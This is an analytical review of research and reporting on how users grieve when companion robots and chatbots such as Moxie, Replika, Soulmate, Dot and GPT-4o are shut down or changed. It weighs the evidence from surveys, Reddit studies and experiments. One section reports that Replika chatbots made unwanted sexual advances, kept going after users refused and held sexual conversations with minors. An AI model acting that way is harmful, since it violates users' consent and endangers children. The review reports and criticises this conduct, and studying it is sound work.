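*I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) dismisses OpenMoxie as damage control that shifted the company's crisis onto families. That seems too harsh, since the engineers could have done nothing, but the complaint that families had to do the work is fair. Nobody has published a count of how many robots OpenMoxie kept running.

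Cagiltay, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, similarly conclude that, in the shutdown as a whole, the emotional, technical and communicative work fell to parents because Moxie had no organised ending. Companies often design a robot's first days in the home carefully, to encourage a bond, but give far less thought to its last. The researchers analysed Embodied's public messages and users' reactions online, looking for points where the company could have prepared people for their last conversations with the robot. These sources are well suited to showing what the company failed to provide, but not how most families coped.

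Khan and Blagrove describe the retirement of a platform as a loss with no natural equivalent. In their account, it comes abruptly and without warning, affects every user in the same way at once, and allows no tapering of contact or chance of reunion. This description fits the robots poorly. Aibos failed one by one over years, and some were repaired. Jibo's owners were warned and kept some functions. Moxie came closest, but even its owners had seven weeks' notice and, if they were good with computers, a way to get the robot working again. Some of these differences came from companies' choices and others from volunteers' work, so this kind of loss doesn't have to be abrupt.

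### Whom the public holds responsible

Yang and colleagues studied whom people blame when a child loses a robot. They searched social media for videos of the Moxie shutdown, found 11 relevant ones among 280 results, and edited four that showed distressed children into a four-minute film. They showed it to 72 American adults recruited through a paid survey site and asked open-ended questions about who was responsible, what would have prevented the suffering, and whether such services should have to continue.

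Participants blamed the company most often, and many also blamed parents, developers, marketers or the government. Those who blamed the company criticised its finances, its marketing of a machine as a friend, and a design that left the robot useless without servers. Many suggested a final software update to preserve basic functions, and some wanted owners to be able to run their own servers, apparently without knowing about OpenMoxie. Those who blamed parents thought the parents should have limited the child's time with Moxie and explained that it was not alive.

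Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue, and a substantial group was unsure. Some opponents asked who would pay for servers when the company was bankrupt. Others thought the attachment itself was unhealthy, or that children must learn to cope with loss. The researchers had just shown respondents four minutes of crying children and asked who was responsible for the children's "suffering", which should have made respondents more sympathetic. Many still opposed a duty to continue, which suggests the public would not clearly support one.

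The study is less useful for comparing groups. Yang and colleagues report that Democrats tended to blame the company and favour legislation, while Republicans stressed parents' duties and market solutions, but 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans are too few for much confidence in the difference. They also write that their findings mandate offline functions in companion robots. Such functions may be sensible engineering, but 72 opinions aren't evidence that they are required.

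More importantly, the survey measured adults' opinions about children they had seen in a film, not what happened to any child. The researchers chose not to approach affected families, partly to avoid adding to their distress. The clips show that some children cried when they heard the news, but nobody has published measurements of how those children were a month later.

### What children do without the robot

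Marion Kern, a Viennese psychologist, feared that Moxie's shutdown would seriously affect autistic children. In Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, she said that a robot is often the only window to the world that such a child will allow. If so, suddenly losing it would leave the child more isolated.

A randomised trial of a different robot produced partly contrary results. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used Qrobot, a commercial social robot. They assigned families either to keep the robot for eight weeks or to have it removed from the home. At the start, middle and end, they measured the children's anxiety, interest in other people, empathy and understanding of emotions. They also interviewed the children's guardians.

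The children who kept the robot became less anxious, but those who lost it improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions and empathic behaviour towards caregivers and other children. Guardians' accounts suggested that children without the robot turned to people, while those who had it directed much of their social effort at the robot. Meng and colleagues conclude that a child can enjoy a robot and find it calming without using the social skills with people.

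Because the trial assigned children at random, it is far stronger evidence of cause than videos or forum posts. It supports Kern's view that the robot was a real comfort, since the children who kept it benefited in that way. It counts against the idea that taking a robot away just leaves an autistic child with less contact. But the trial was small, and guardians knew which group their child was in. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that removing the robot changes a household in several ways. Parents may have spent more time with the child, or the child may have turned to other media, and the researchers kept no logs that would show whether either happened. The removal was also planned, and researchers stayed in touch with families throughout, so the trial can't show how a child reacts when a company fails two weeks before Christmas.

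Children also outgrow robots that still work. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study by Zhao and McEwen of 19 families who had been given a robot for reading practice. After the children had outgrown it, 18 of the families still had the robot and continued to charge it, display it and find new places for it in household routines. These children could let the relationship fade at their own pace while the robot stayed available, an option that a server shutdown removes whatever stage the child has reached.

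### A robot arm that folds before it stops

Jibo's makers assumed that a designed farewell was better than having the robot suddenly go silent. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, tested a similar assumption in a laboratory in Israel. They used an industrial robot arm with no face or voice, so that any social reaction to it would come from its movement.

Forty students each spent about two minutes sorting screws while a robot arm, controlled remotely by an experimenter, leaned towards them and moved as though it were following the work. The researcher then asked the student to switch the arm off, supposedly to stop it overheating. For half the students, every motor cut out at once, which is how robots normally shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself, as if falling asleep, before the motors cut out. The researchers assigned students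 to the groups at random, balancing them for gender and existing attitudes to robots. Afterwards, they interviewed the students and had them rate the arm on standard scales.

| | Motors cut out at once | Arm folded first |
|---|---|---|
| Described the shutdown in negative terms, such as dying | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Wanted a different shutdown movement | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average likeability (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.84 |
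| Average animacy, or how alive it seemed (1 to 5) | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| Average intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 3.61 |

The difference in how people described the shutdown is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in likeability is borderline. Students who saw the arm collapse called the shutdown sad, aggressive or tragic. Several suggested, without having seen the other version, that the arm should lower itself or fold up. People evidently saw a few seconds of movement as a kind of ending, even in a machine they had just seen for the first time.

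The experiment was very different from a permanent loss. The students had known the arm for only two minutes, switched it off themselves for a practical reason, and had no cause to think it would never run again. Oberlender and Erel interviewed them immediately and have no later measurements, and they acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment isolates the shock of the moment, which a better movement can reduce, although even in the gentler version one student found it strange that the arm "was there with you, and then it's not there anymore." It doesn't measure how people feel when they miss a companion for days.

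The folding movement could also cause problems in a real closure. It made the arm seem more alive, which might strengthen a bond that is about to end. Thinking of a robot as asleep is harmless when its owner will use it again the next day, but a child whose Moxie appears to fall asleep on the day the servers close may wait for it to wake up.

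## Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023

After February 2023, Replika's chatbots deflected the sexual advances they had previously returned, and many users felt that a stranger had replaced their companion. The chatbots could still talk, unlike the Moxie robot after its servers closed.

Luka launched the Replika app in 2017. By early 2023 the company said it had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers, according to Tong's March 2023 Reuters report, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* For about $70 a year, subscribers could make their companion a romantic partner and engage in erotic roleplay with it. Roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, according to a 2022 business case study that De Freitas and colleagues cite.

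Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that the company had never promised adult content and that users had learned to get it from the AI models. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, said the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised this could sell subscriptions. Luka had also advertised "spicy selfies" from the chatbots, so subscribers had some reason to think sexual content was part of what they were paying for.

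### The Italian order and an unannounced change

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, cites press reports of tests on Replika. According to Digital Policy Alert's English summary, *Issued provisional order banning Luka/Replika from processing Italian users' data*, the main ground was inappropriate replies that put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk. The app had no age check and asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue if it did not comply.

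Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a response to the Garante's order. Kuyda told Tong that the change had nothing to do with the order or investors, and that she had felt a need to set safety standards. The timing favours the first account, because users began reporting the change shortly after the Garante announced its order. But the order covered only Italians' data, so Luka itself chose to remove the feature for adults in other countries.

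Luka did not announce the removal, so users discovered it when their companions answered sexual messages with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* quotes a researcher named Rocha, who says particular words triggered corporate-sounding scripts, some with a legal tone. Some users also reported that their companions no longer seemed to remember who they were, according to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023).

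Over the next two weeks, users had to guess what was happening. Kuyda wrote on Reddit about "additional safety measures and filters" without saying what they were. The administrator of a Facebook group then claimed to have heard from Luka that erotic roleplay was over. A few days later, some of it seemed to return. Vice's test chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex one Tuesday and suggested kissing the next day. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. They read the forum every day, so their worry is some evidence that users were at risk, but it doesn't show how many.

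Tong interviewed Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. He sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. He called her "a shell of her former self" and added, "what breaks my heart is that she knows it." Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users often separate the companion from the company and software behind it. Butterworth, for example, spoke of Lily Rose as another victim of the update. This separation helps explain how users could be furious with Luka and still feel loyal to the chatbot that was rejecting them.

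Butterworth said that the isolation was the worst part, and asked how he could tell anyone around him that he was grieving. His wife knew about Lily Rose but did not take the relationship seriously. This is disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people do not recognize as legitimate. Online, he met a woman in California who was also mourning a chatbot, and they began texting and roleplaying.

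### The restoration in March

On 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that the only way to make up for some users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", as Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) reports. People who joined later did not get this option, but Luka planned a separate app for them for romantic relationships, with advice from psychologists, according to Vice's technology site, Motherboard.

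Luka described this as giving users a "version history" and said that it would still not support erotic content. Business Insider (2023) corrected a story that had described the feature as restored. The distinction made little difference to users. Butterworth switched to the earlier version at three in the morning and found that Lily Rose was immediately sexual again, but he now worried that the developers would forget her as an obsolete model. Some users had already moved to Soulmate, which closed later that year.

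The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This is one of the few figures from the episode that includes people who never posted about it. It suggests that users who urgently wanted the old version were a small minority, although 2% of 2 million people would still be 40,000. Many users may not yet have heard about the option, and Kuyda does not appear to have published a later figure.

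### What the Reddit posts show

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies on companion users, one of which directly examined the February change. They collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. The posts came from 3,784 people, about 0.2% of the users Luka claimed. The researchers used language models to label each post's tone and main emotion, and searched for terms that suggest mental-health problems, such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone".

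| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 (25% of posts) | 141 (38% of posts) |
| Posts with a mental-health term | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts with the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of negative posts per day rose sixfold, but their share of all posts rose by only about half because total posting also rose sharply. Positive posts more than doubled. The researchers examined those labelled joyful and found mainly jokes, irony, ways round the filter and fond memories of how the companion used to be. The negative share stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, except on 25 February, when it was close to normal.

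The number of posts containing mental-health terms rose almost sixteenfold, from 4 to 63, but the total number of posts also rose, from 3,072 to 9,721. The share containing these terms therefore rose about fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, but because there were only four such posts before the change, the 95% margin of error is wide, running from roughly a twofold to a fourteenfold rise. That range also assumes that each post is independent of the others, which is doubtful when the same people post repeatedly and reply to one another.

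A match is not a diagnosis, because the list also matches posts from people who say Replika once helped with their PTSD or who are worried about another user. One alarming post that the researchers quote describes a past crisis and a feared one. Its writer had survived a suicide attempt with Replika's help and feared they would not get over losing the chatbot. Part of the rise in matches may come from people who had not been posting before, as may part of the darker tone.

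De Freitas and colleagues manually checked 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's struggles, 32 linked those struggles to changes in Replika, and 24 linked them to a feeling of having lost the companion. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the posts, and since the keyword search matched only 67 in two months, at least 33 must have come from elsewhere. Still, about two thirds of the posts did not describe a mental-health struggle, so counting such posts overstates how many people were struggling. Nearly everyone who did describe a struggle blamed the change.

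A similar check of 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad gave firmer results. Sixty-five clearly expressed sadness, 60 tied it to changes in the companion, and 40 to its total loss. The removal almost certainly upset people in these forums. The word "refund" became more than thirty times as common, compared with five times for the mental-health terms, and appeared in five times as many posts as those terms did. Many users therefore also reacted as customers who had lost something they paid for.

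### How close users felt to their companions

Two of the five studies asked Replika users about the relationship itself. In the first, 101 users rated how close they felt to their companion and to the people and other products in their lives. On average, they felt closer to Replika than to their best human friend. In the second, the imagined-loss study, users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite brand but less than a pet. The researchers had planned that analysis in advance and controlled for how often people used each thing, so Replika's score does not simply reflect frequent use.

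Both studies drew participants from Replika's online communities, whose members may be unusually loyal, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. The surveys also took place when negative feeling in the Replika forums was at its highest ever. People who had just lost part of their relationship with Replika, or had watched others lose it, may have rated that relationship as closer than they would have in an ordinary month. The result about best friends comes from committed users during a crisis and shouldn't be applied to all 2 million users.

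*Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion forums on Reddit, found that less than 8% of posts about relationships were mainly about sex or erotic roleplay, while companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. The figure for sex may be low because the study gave each post a single main topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned sex counted as companionship. People may also prefer not to discuss sex with strangers. Even so, the Replika protest was unusual in being about sex. Users' grief makes more sense if many of them took the refusal of sex as a sign that the whole relationship had changed.

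### Why a colder companion seemed like a different one

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, a user's perception that a changed companion is no longer the one they knew. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. In one study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine a pill that permanently alters one part of somebody's mind. Participants were most likely to say the pill would create a completely different person if it changed morality, followed by personality, memories, desires and, last, abilities such as sight. Relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases also saw the greatest break in identity when the illness damaged the person's moral character. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that the traits people treat as essential are the ones that matter most to relationships.

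If people judge chatbots in the same way, an update's effect should depend on whether it changes how the companion treats its user. A new avatar would matter little. But if a companion that had been affectionate for three years began giving legal-sounding refusals, it would seem like someone else. The user would mourn the old companion and value the new one less, even though the app, the name and the chat history remained.

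*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, reports that some users saw the filtering of sexual content as a change in their companion's personality, not in company policy. One complained, "My replika isn't his horny self". Poonsiriwong and colleagues, citing *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), report depression and traumatic responses after the update among users who called their companions "lobotomized" or "like a stranger". Zhang and colleagues collected posts and screenshots from Replika's main Reddit forum up to 14 March 2023, so their data include the first weeks after the removal. But their aim was to classify Replika's harmful behavior, not to measure reactions to the removal.

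### An imagined update and an option to go back

To test the explanation, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 499 people through a paid survey site and analysed 320 after excluding those who did not really use companion apps. Everyone imagined that their app had updated that day. The researchers randomly told some that the companion thought and acted as before, and others that it had lost interest in deep conversation, was cold, and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company allowed users to go back to the original companion. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, how much less they would value the companion, and how much it seemed like a different one.

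When the companion turned cold, average mourning was 51 out of 100 without the option to restore the original and 39 with it. When the companion had not changed, the option instead raised average mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers think the offer may have made people suspect a hidden change. That seems plausible, since few companies would offer to undo an update that had changed nothing.

A cold companion raised expected mourning by 42 points when people had no option to go back and by 23 points when they did. But about two fifths of that reduction came from people whose companion was unchanged, who expected to mourn more when they had the option. Averaged over both groups, the option made no reliable difference to mourning. It helped people who had lost something but slightly unsettled those who hadn't, which matters for any company considering offering it to everyone. Even with the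 option, people with a cold companion expected to mourn more than twice as much as those whose companion was unchanged.

The researchers had expected the option to switch back to ease people's grief once they had decided that their companion was a different one. The data better fitted the explanation that the option made people less likely to decide this. The researchers settled on that explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it is right, users could benefit from the option without using it, and the low number who switched back in March 2023 would not mean that the offer did nothing for the rest.

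### Improvements that people would mourn

In the last of the five studies, De Freitas and colleagues asked whether people would also mourn after an upgrade. They recruited 418 people in the same way and analysed 302. One group imagined no real change. Another imagined that the companion had become much better at following a conversation and understanding the emotions in it. A third imagined that it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, an idea the researchers took from the film *Her*.

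| Imagined update | Seemed a different companion (0 to 100) | Mourning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better at language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to thousands, in love with hundreds | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both upgraded companions were technically more capable, but they reported more mourning for both than for an unchanged companion. The third group's high score is not very surprising, because learning that a partner loves 600 other people is bad news even if the partner has become more capable. The middle row is more relevant to ordinary updates. Improving only the companion's language raised mourning by about 7 points. This effect is small, but a developer who looks only at tests of ability would not expect it.

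The middle row also raises a difficulty for the identity explanation. People who imagined the better conversationalist rated it fairly high on being a different companion, but did not expect to mourn much. The two upgrades differed by about 12 points on identity and 19 on mourning. So a perceived change of identity does not seem enough for strong grief, and the user probably also has to feel that the relationship has got worse. De Freitas and colleagues similarly single out changes that harm the social relationship.

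### Whether the removal caused the harm

De Freitas and colleagues say they provide the first causal evidence that a company's changes to a companion can make users mourn and can damage their mental health. The experiments support part of this claim. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the description of a cold companion must have caused the higher ratings. But participants rated an imagined update, a minute or so after reading about it, and may have misjudged how a real one would make them feel. They also differed from the people who lost most in February 2023. Most thought of their companion as a friend, and 77% had no subscription, which erotic roleplay officially required.

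The experiments are also weaker evidence for the mechanism than for the effect of the coldness. The researchers varied the update, not the perception of identity, and participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page. A statistical model can show that the two ratings go together as the explanation predicts, but it cannot rule out that people felt rejected, expected to grieve for that reason, and said the companion seemed different because they were upset.

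The Reddit study concerns a real loss but has no randomised comparison, because Luka changed the app for everyone at once. The researchers compared posts before and after 3 February, without projecting the earlier trend forward or using other forums as a comparison, as Do and colleagues later did. That month, users also feared that governments would ban the technology or that Luka would sell it, the selfies stopped, rumours spread of a large new language model, and Luka may have adjusted its filters more than once. Some of the distress may have come from the uncertainty rather than the loss of roleplay, and an announcement could have reduced that part.

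If the removal caused the distress, distress should have fallen after the March restoration in posts by people who got their old companion back, relative to posts by people who did not switch. The study's Reddit data end in February, so they cannot show whether this happened.

The evidence that the removal upset many active users is strong. The change in tone was sudden and large, people said what they were upset about, and the experiments show that users expect to mourn a companion that becomes colder. The evidence that the removal worsened users' mental health is much weaker. It consists of 63 posts that matched a word list, a hand check that confirmed about a third of the posts it examined, and ratings of imagined events. Nobody appears to have measured the same users' mental health before and after the update.

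### Users who had wanted the sexual messages to stop

In January 2023, the month before the removal, Vice's technology site reported that Replika companions were making unwanted sexual advances to users, including people on the free version. One man said his Replika tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. A woman whose Replika had helped with her depression said it one day told her it had dreamed of raping her. Some reviewers who complained of sexual advances said they had told the app they were underage.

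Zhang and colleagues gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts, mostly screenshots, that 10,149 users had posted over six years. They coded 2,000 by hand, then used GPT-4o to classify most of the excerpts. Of the harmful instances they found, 1,678 (16.3%) were sexual misconduct, which included advances that continued after a user objected and sexual conversations with minors. That is nearly 5% of all the excerpts, but users choose which conversations to post, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower or higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute the removal to anger about these advances, a third explanation alongside Kuyda's and that of De Freitas and colleagues.

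*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of reviews of the app, found that the disappointed included long-term users who had come to Replika for mental health support. One found it painful to watch the app turn from "an AI therapy bot to an AI e-thot". These users had also seen a companion they relied on change, in their case by becoming sexual. The February update may have brought the old companion back for some of them, but researchers do not appear to have asked them.

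The Italian regulator, the Garante, later concluded that the infringements it had alleged in February 2023 had occurred and that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision of 10 April 2025, which Luka has challenged in court.

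Luka therefore had good reasons to act in February 2023, but it did not have to treat all sexual content alike. Unwanted advances and access by children were serious harms, but a working age check and a companion that stopped when told to would have prevented much of both. Removing the feature for everyone took it from adults who had asked and paid for it. In March, Luka let established users return to the old version if they wished. This respected those adults' wishes but also brought back a chatbot that had continued making advances after other users refused them.

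## Companion apps that closed: Soulmate and Dot

Many people who left Replika after it removed erotic roleplay moved to Soulmate, a smaller app where they could text or call a companion. Some stayed even after Replika restored the old version. Soulmate still had only a few thousand active users when it closed in September 2023, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, which draws on interviews by the news site Insider.

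After a change of ownership, the company behind Soulmate closed the app, apparently for business reasons. Users had about a week's notice, and Do and colleagues found no refund, data export or similar help. Unlike Replika's users in February, Soulmate's users at least knew what would happen and roughly when.

### How Banks studied the closure

Jaime Banks noticed users discussing the coming shutdown online. As soon as she had ethics approval, she posted a request for participants on their forum. Her published analysis covers 58 people. Syracuse University's iSchool, where she works, says she surveyed 60, so she presumably left two out of the analysis.

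Banks asked people open-ended questions about what their companions had meant to them and how the loss affected them. She then coded the answers inductively, building the categories from what people wrote rather than from a list drawn up beforehand. This suits a subject that few researchers had studied, because a fixed questionnaire can only measure reactions its designer has thought of. However, the number of people who mention a theme is hard to interpret. Someone who did not mention death may have rejected the idea, or may just have been writing about something else.

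### What users meant by death

Most of the 58 users experienced the shutdown as both an emotional and a technological event, and they often described it as a literal or metaphorical death. Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship* quotes Banks calling this "an actual or metaphorical person-loss". Some users said they had lost a close friend or the love of their life. Others had lost an imagined family, which for one user included a dog. That user wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created."

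These users could call the loss a death and still know they had been talking to software. The word can be a metaphor for how the loss felt. It can also be meant literally, because a particular character that shared a history with the user ceased to exist. A user can believe that without believing that the character had feelings or suffered when the servers stopped.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the users Banks studied moved between seeing Soulmate's closure as the retirement of a product, the end of a relationship and a death. Lai adds that how they coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Banks distinguished between users who saw it as a person, an idea, a set of data, a platform or merely a function. Users who thought the companion could move to another service tried to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate grieved its loss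 as an irrevocable death.

If this is right, two people who lose the same app on the same day can suffer different losses, and a tool for exporting conversations would help one much more than the other. But the influence could also run the other way, since someone who has just rebuilt a companion successfully has good reason to conclude that it was portable all along. Banks collected users' answers at around one point in time, so they can't show whether the belief or the rebuilding came first.

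### What users did in the last week

The most detailed accounts of coping come from Insider's interviews. A user who called herself Hilary Coyote online had been "freaked out" when her companion, Allur, first told her it loved her. When she learned that Soulmate was closing, she cried all night. She talked to Allur about it, and the chatbot urged her to seek comfort from other users on Reddit. She did, and also set up a support group on Zoom.

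Advance notice of the closure had an unusual advantage for Coyote, who could still turn to Allur for comfort for a week while she found people who understood. How well this works depends on what the chatbot says, and one that begged its user not to leave could make the week much worse.

Coyote also asked Allur whether she should recreate it elsewhere, and it told her not to. A language model's answer to such a question depends heavily on the wording and the preceding conversation, so it is weak evidence of anything like a settled wish. Coyote accepted the answer, and on the day before the shutdown she mourned Allur with a spiritual ritual she had made up. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more closure among users who ended the relationship themselves. Coyote did not choose the shutdown, but holding her farewell a day early let her decide how her own relationship ended.

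Other users posted memorials on Reddit, commissioned portraits of their companions or organised digital funerals. A repair firm and a temple arrange ceremonies for Aibo's owners, but Soulmate's users had to improvise their own within days. On Reddit, they also found people who took their loss seriously. Banks worries about people without that support, who "may be going through deep grief with no support."

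### Saving a persona and rebuilding it

When Mike Hepp learned of the closure, he asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions, and he later used the answers to build a copy on another app, Kindroid. Hepp was married, and his wife knew about Sam. Other users moved their companions to Paradot or Chai.

A companion of this kind has roughly three parts: the language model that writes the replies, a description of the character, and a record of past conversations. Users can copy the description and, if the app allows it, the conversations, but the model stays with the company. So users collect the old companion's traits and write instructions that make a different model imitate them. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, describes people cloning companions in this way. The clone can have the old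 companion's name, memories and habits of speech, but the new model will probably phrase some things differently.

Hepp dealt with the move to Kindroid by writing it into the backstory that the app asks users for. In his version, a hurricane destroyed the Soulmate developers' offices in Florida, and he went looking for Sam and found her inside Kindroid. "She really has picked up where we left off," he told Insider.

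His account shows that rebuilding can satisfy someone, at least at first. How often it does, and for how long, is unknown. Rebuilding also leaves the user dependent on another company. Anyone who went from Replika to Soulmate and then to Kindroid was on a third app within a year.

Users in China had improvised in similar ways earlier in 2023, when the startup Timedomain closed Him after four months. Him was a voice companion that sent daily messages and was popular with young women. HOLO's *Chinese AI Voice Startup Kills Chatbot, Devastating Users* (2023) quotes the reporter Viola Zhou's account of users who rushed to record calls and cloned the voices. Some approached investors, hoping someone would keep the app going. So the urge to save a companion was not limited to one English-language forum or to people who had already been through the Replika change.

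### Users who minded less

A few of the people Banks surveyed said only that they were disappointed. That is unsurprising, because not everyone uses companion apps for the relationship. Banks notes that some use them out of boredom, to express themselves or to take their minds off their problems. The psychologist Rose Guingrich sees similar differences in her ongoing trial of people new to companion apps, according to Scientific American. Participants who treat the chatbot as a tool use it like a search engine, and those who treat it as an extension of their own mind use it like a journal. Only those who see it as a separate agent seem to form a friendship with it.

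Mildly disappointed users are probably much more common than Banks's sample suggests, since she recruited on a forum where people were already mourning.

A closure can also help users. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that in some of the studies they reviewed, users gradually regained control over their use or put more time into relationships with people. In other studies, users' grief remained unresolved. These findings come from several platforms, and nobody has shown how many of Soulmate's users had either outcome.

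### What 58 people from a forum can show

Soulmate's closure soon became a standard example in arguments about companion apps. Fortune (2024) reported that experts worried about the lack of a legal or ethical framework for these apps cited users' distress when companies changed them or suddenly shut them down, as happened with Soulmate. Banks's study supports part of that argument well, because it establishes that some adults who understand what a chatbot is still grieve deeply when they lose one. A few dozen detailed accounts written at the time are enough to show that such grief occurs, and they are better evidence of it than a large survey conducted a year later would be.

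They are not enough to say how common such grief was. Suppose that Soulmate had 3,000 active users. The 58 would then be about 2% of them. Even if every one of the 58 was devastated, the share of all users who were devastated could lie anywhere from 2% to nearly 100%. Had Banks been able to pick 58 users at random, and had half of them reported deep grief, the 95% margin of error would have been

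1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 58) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way. That is imprecise but still useful. No such margin applies to people who chose to answer, because a larger sample recruited in the same way would be skewed in the same direction.

Soulmate's users may also have reacted differently from people losing a companion for the first time. Many had already lost a companion, or part of one, on Replika and had cared enough to look for another. That experience could have made the second loss worse, or it could have taught them how to move to another app.

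The wider literature does not fill these gaps. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, including work on Soulmate, and rated 13 as high quality, but they were rating how well each study carried out its own design. They point out that the reports of anxiety and withdrawal-like reactions come largely from users' online posts, not from clinical diagnoses or standard psychological scales. Their search covered only open-access papers, so it may have missed relevant work behind paywalls.

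### Dot's month of notice

Dot, a companion app for the iPhone, closed two years later with more warning. Sam Whitmore, an engineer, and Jason Yuan, a former Apple designer, launched it in 2024 through their San Francisco startup, New Computer. A journalist for Fast Company Middle East credited it with getting them to cook new recipes and learn a new style of handwriting, which makes it sound like an encouraging personal assistant. Wilkins's *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy* instead describes a chatbot that flirted, listened to people vent and aimed to become a new type of life partner. People who used it in these different ways would have lost different things when it closed.

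On 5 September 2025, the company announced that Dot would keep working until 5 October so that users could download their data (Perez and Zeff, 2025, *Personalized AI companion app Dot is shutting down*). The founders said their visions had diverged and that they would rather close than compromise either one. They acknowledged that many users would "lose access to a friend, confidante, and companion", called this "somewhat unprecedented in software", and said they wanted to give people time to say goodbye.

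Soulmate's users had been through a similar loss two years earlier, so the situation was less unprecedented than Dot's founders thought. But their announcement is unusually direct for a company. They treat the loss as real without claiming that Dot was a person, which gives users some of the recognition that people grieving for a chatbot often lack. Users could also request their data from the app's settings, and the company stopped selling new subscriptions, according to the marketing-software firm Vaizle. Apple's listing shows that the export feature arrived on 12 August, more than three weeks before the announcement.

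It is unclear how many people needed that help. Vaizle notes that New Computer spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands" of people, while outside estimates put lifetime downloads at about 24,500. Even 200,000 people would be about eight times that estimate. Android downloads can't explain the gap, because Dot never had an Android version. The estimate may be wrong, or the company may have been counting something other than downloads. Many people who download an app soon stop opening it, so the number who lost a companion they used regularly was probably far below the company's figure.

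Nobody appears to have published a study of Dot's users. The review by Alcívar Ponce and colleagues includes Soulmate but not Dot, and Do and colleagues do not mention Dot either. The lack of well-known reports of distress might mean that the month's notice worked, but it could equally reflect a small user base, weaker attachments or a lack of research.

A provider may also decide that closing is better for its users than continuing. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes two founders who built a small chatbot for entertainment and then noticed that many of its users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness or expressed thoughts of self-harm, and a small group chatted with the bot incessantly. The founders shut it down. This may have spared some users a growing dependence, but it may also have taken away something that others with very little support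 relied on. Only following up with those users could show which happened more often.

Dot's users had a month's notice, which was long enough for a better study than Banks could do in a week. Researchers could have given users standard questionnaires on loneliness, depression and grief soon after the announcement, and repeated them after one month, six months and a year. The first questionnaire would not have been a true baseline, because users already knew the app was closing, but the later ones would have shown who recovered and how quickly. Researchers could have compared these users with users of a similar app that stayed open. With enough participants, they could also have checked whether users who held a farewell or rebuilt the companion fared better than those who did neither. They would have had to account for attachment, since the most attached users were probably also the most likely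 to do these things.

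## ChatGPT's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and February 2026

Unlike Dot's founders, OpenAI gave no notice when it removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users in August 2025. It gave about two weeks' notice before retiring the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. ChatGPT, a general assistant, kept running both times, but some people had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and for them a newer model in the same app was no substitute.

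OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, presumably as a joke. Within hours, users were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. A student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (press coverage quoted by Lai). Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

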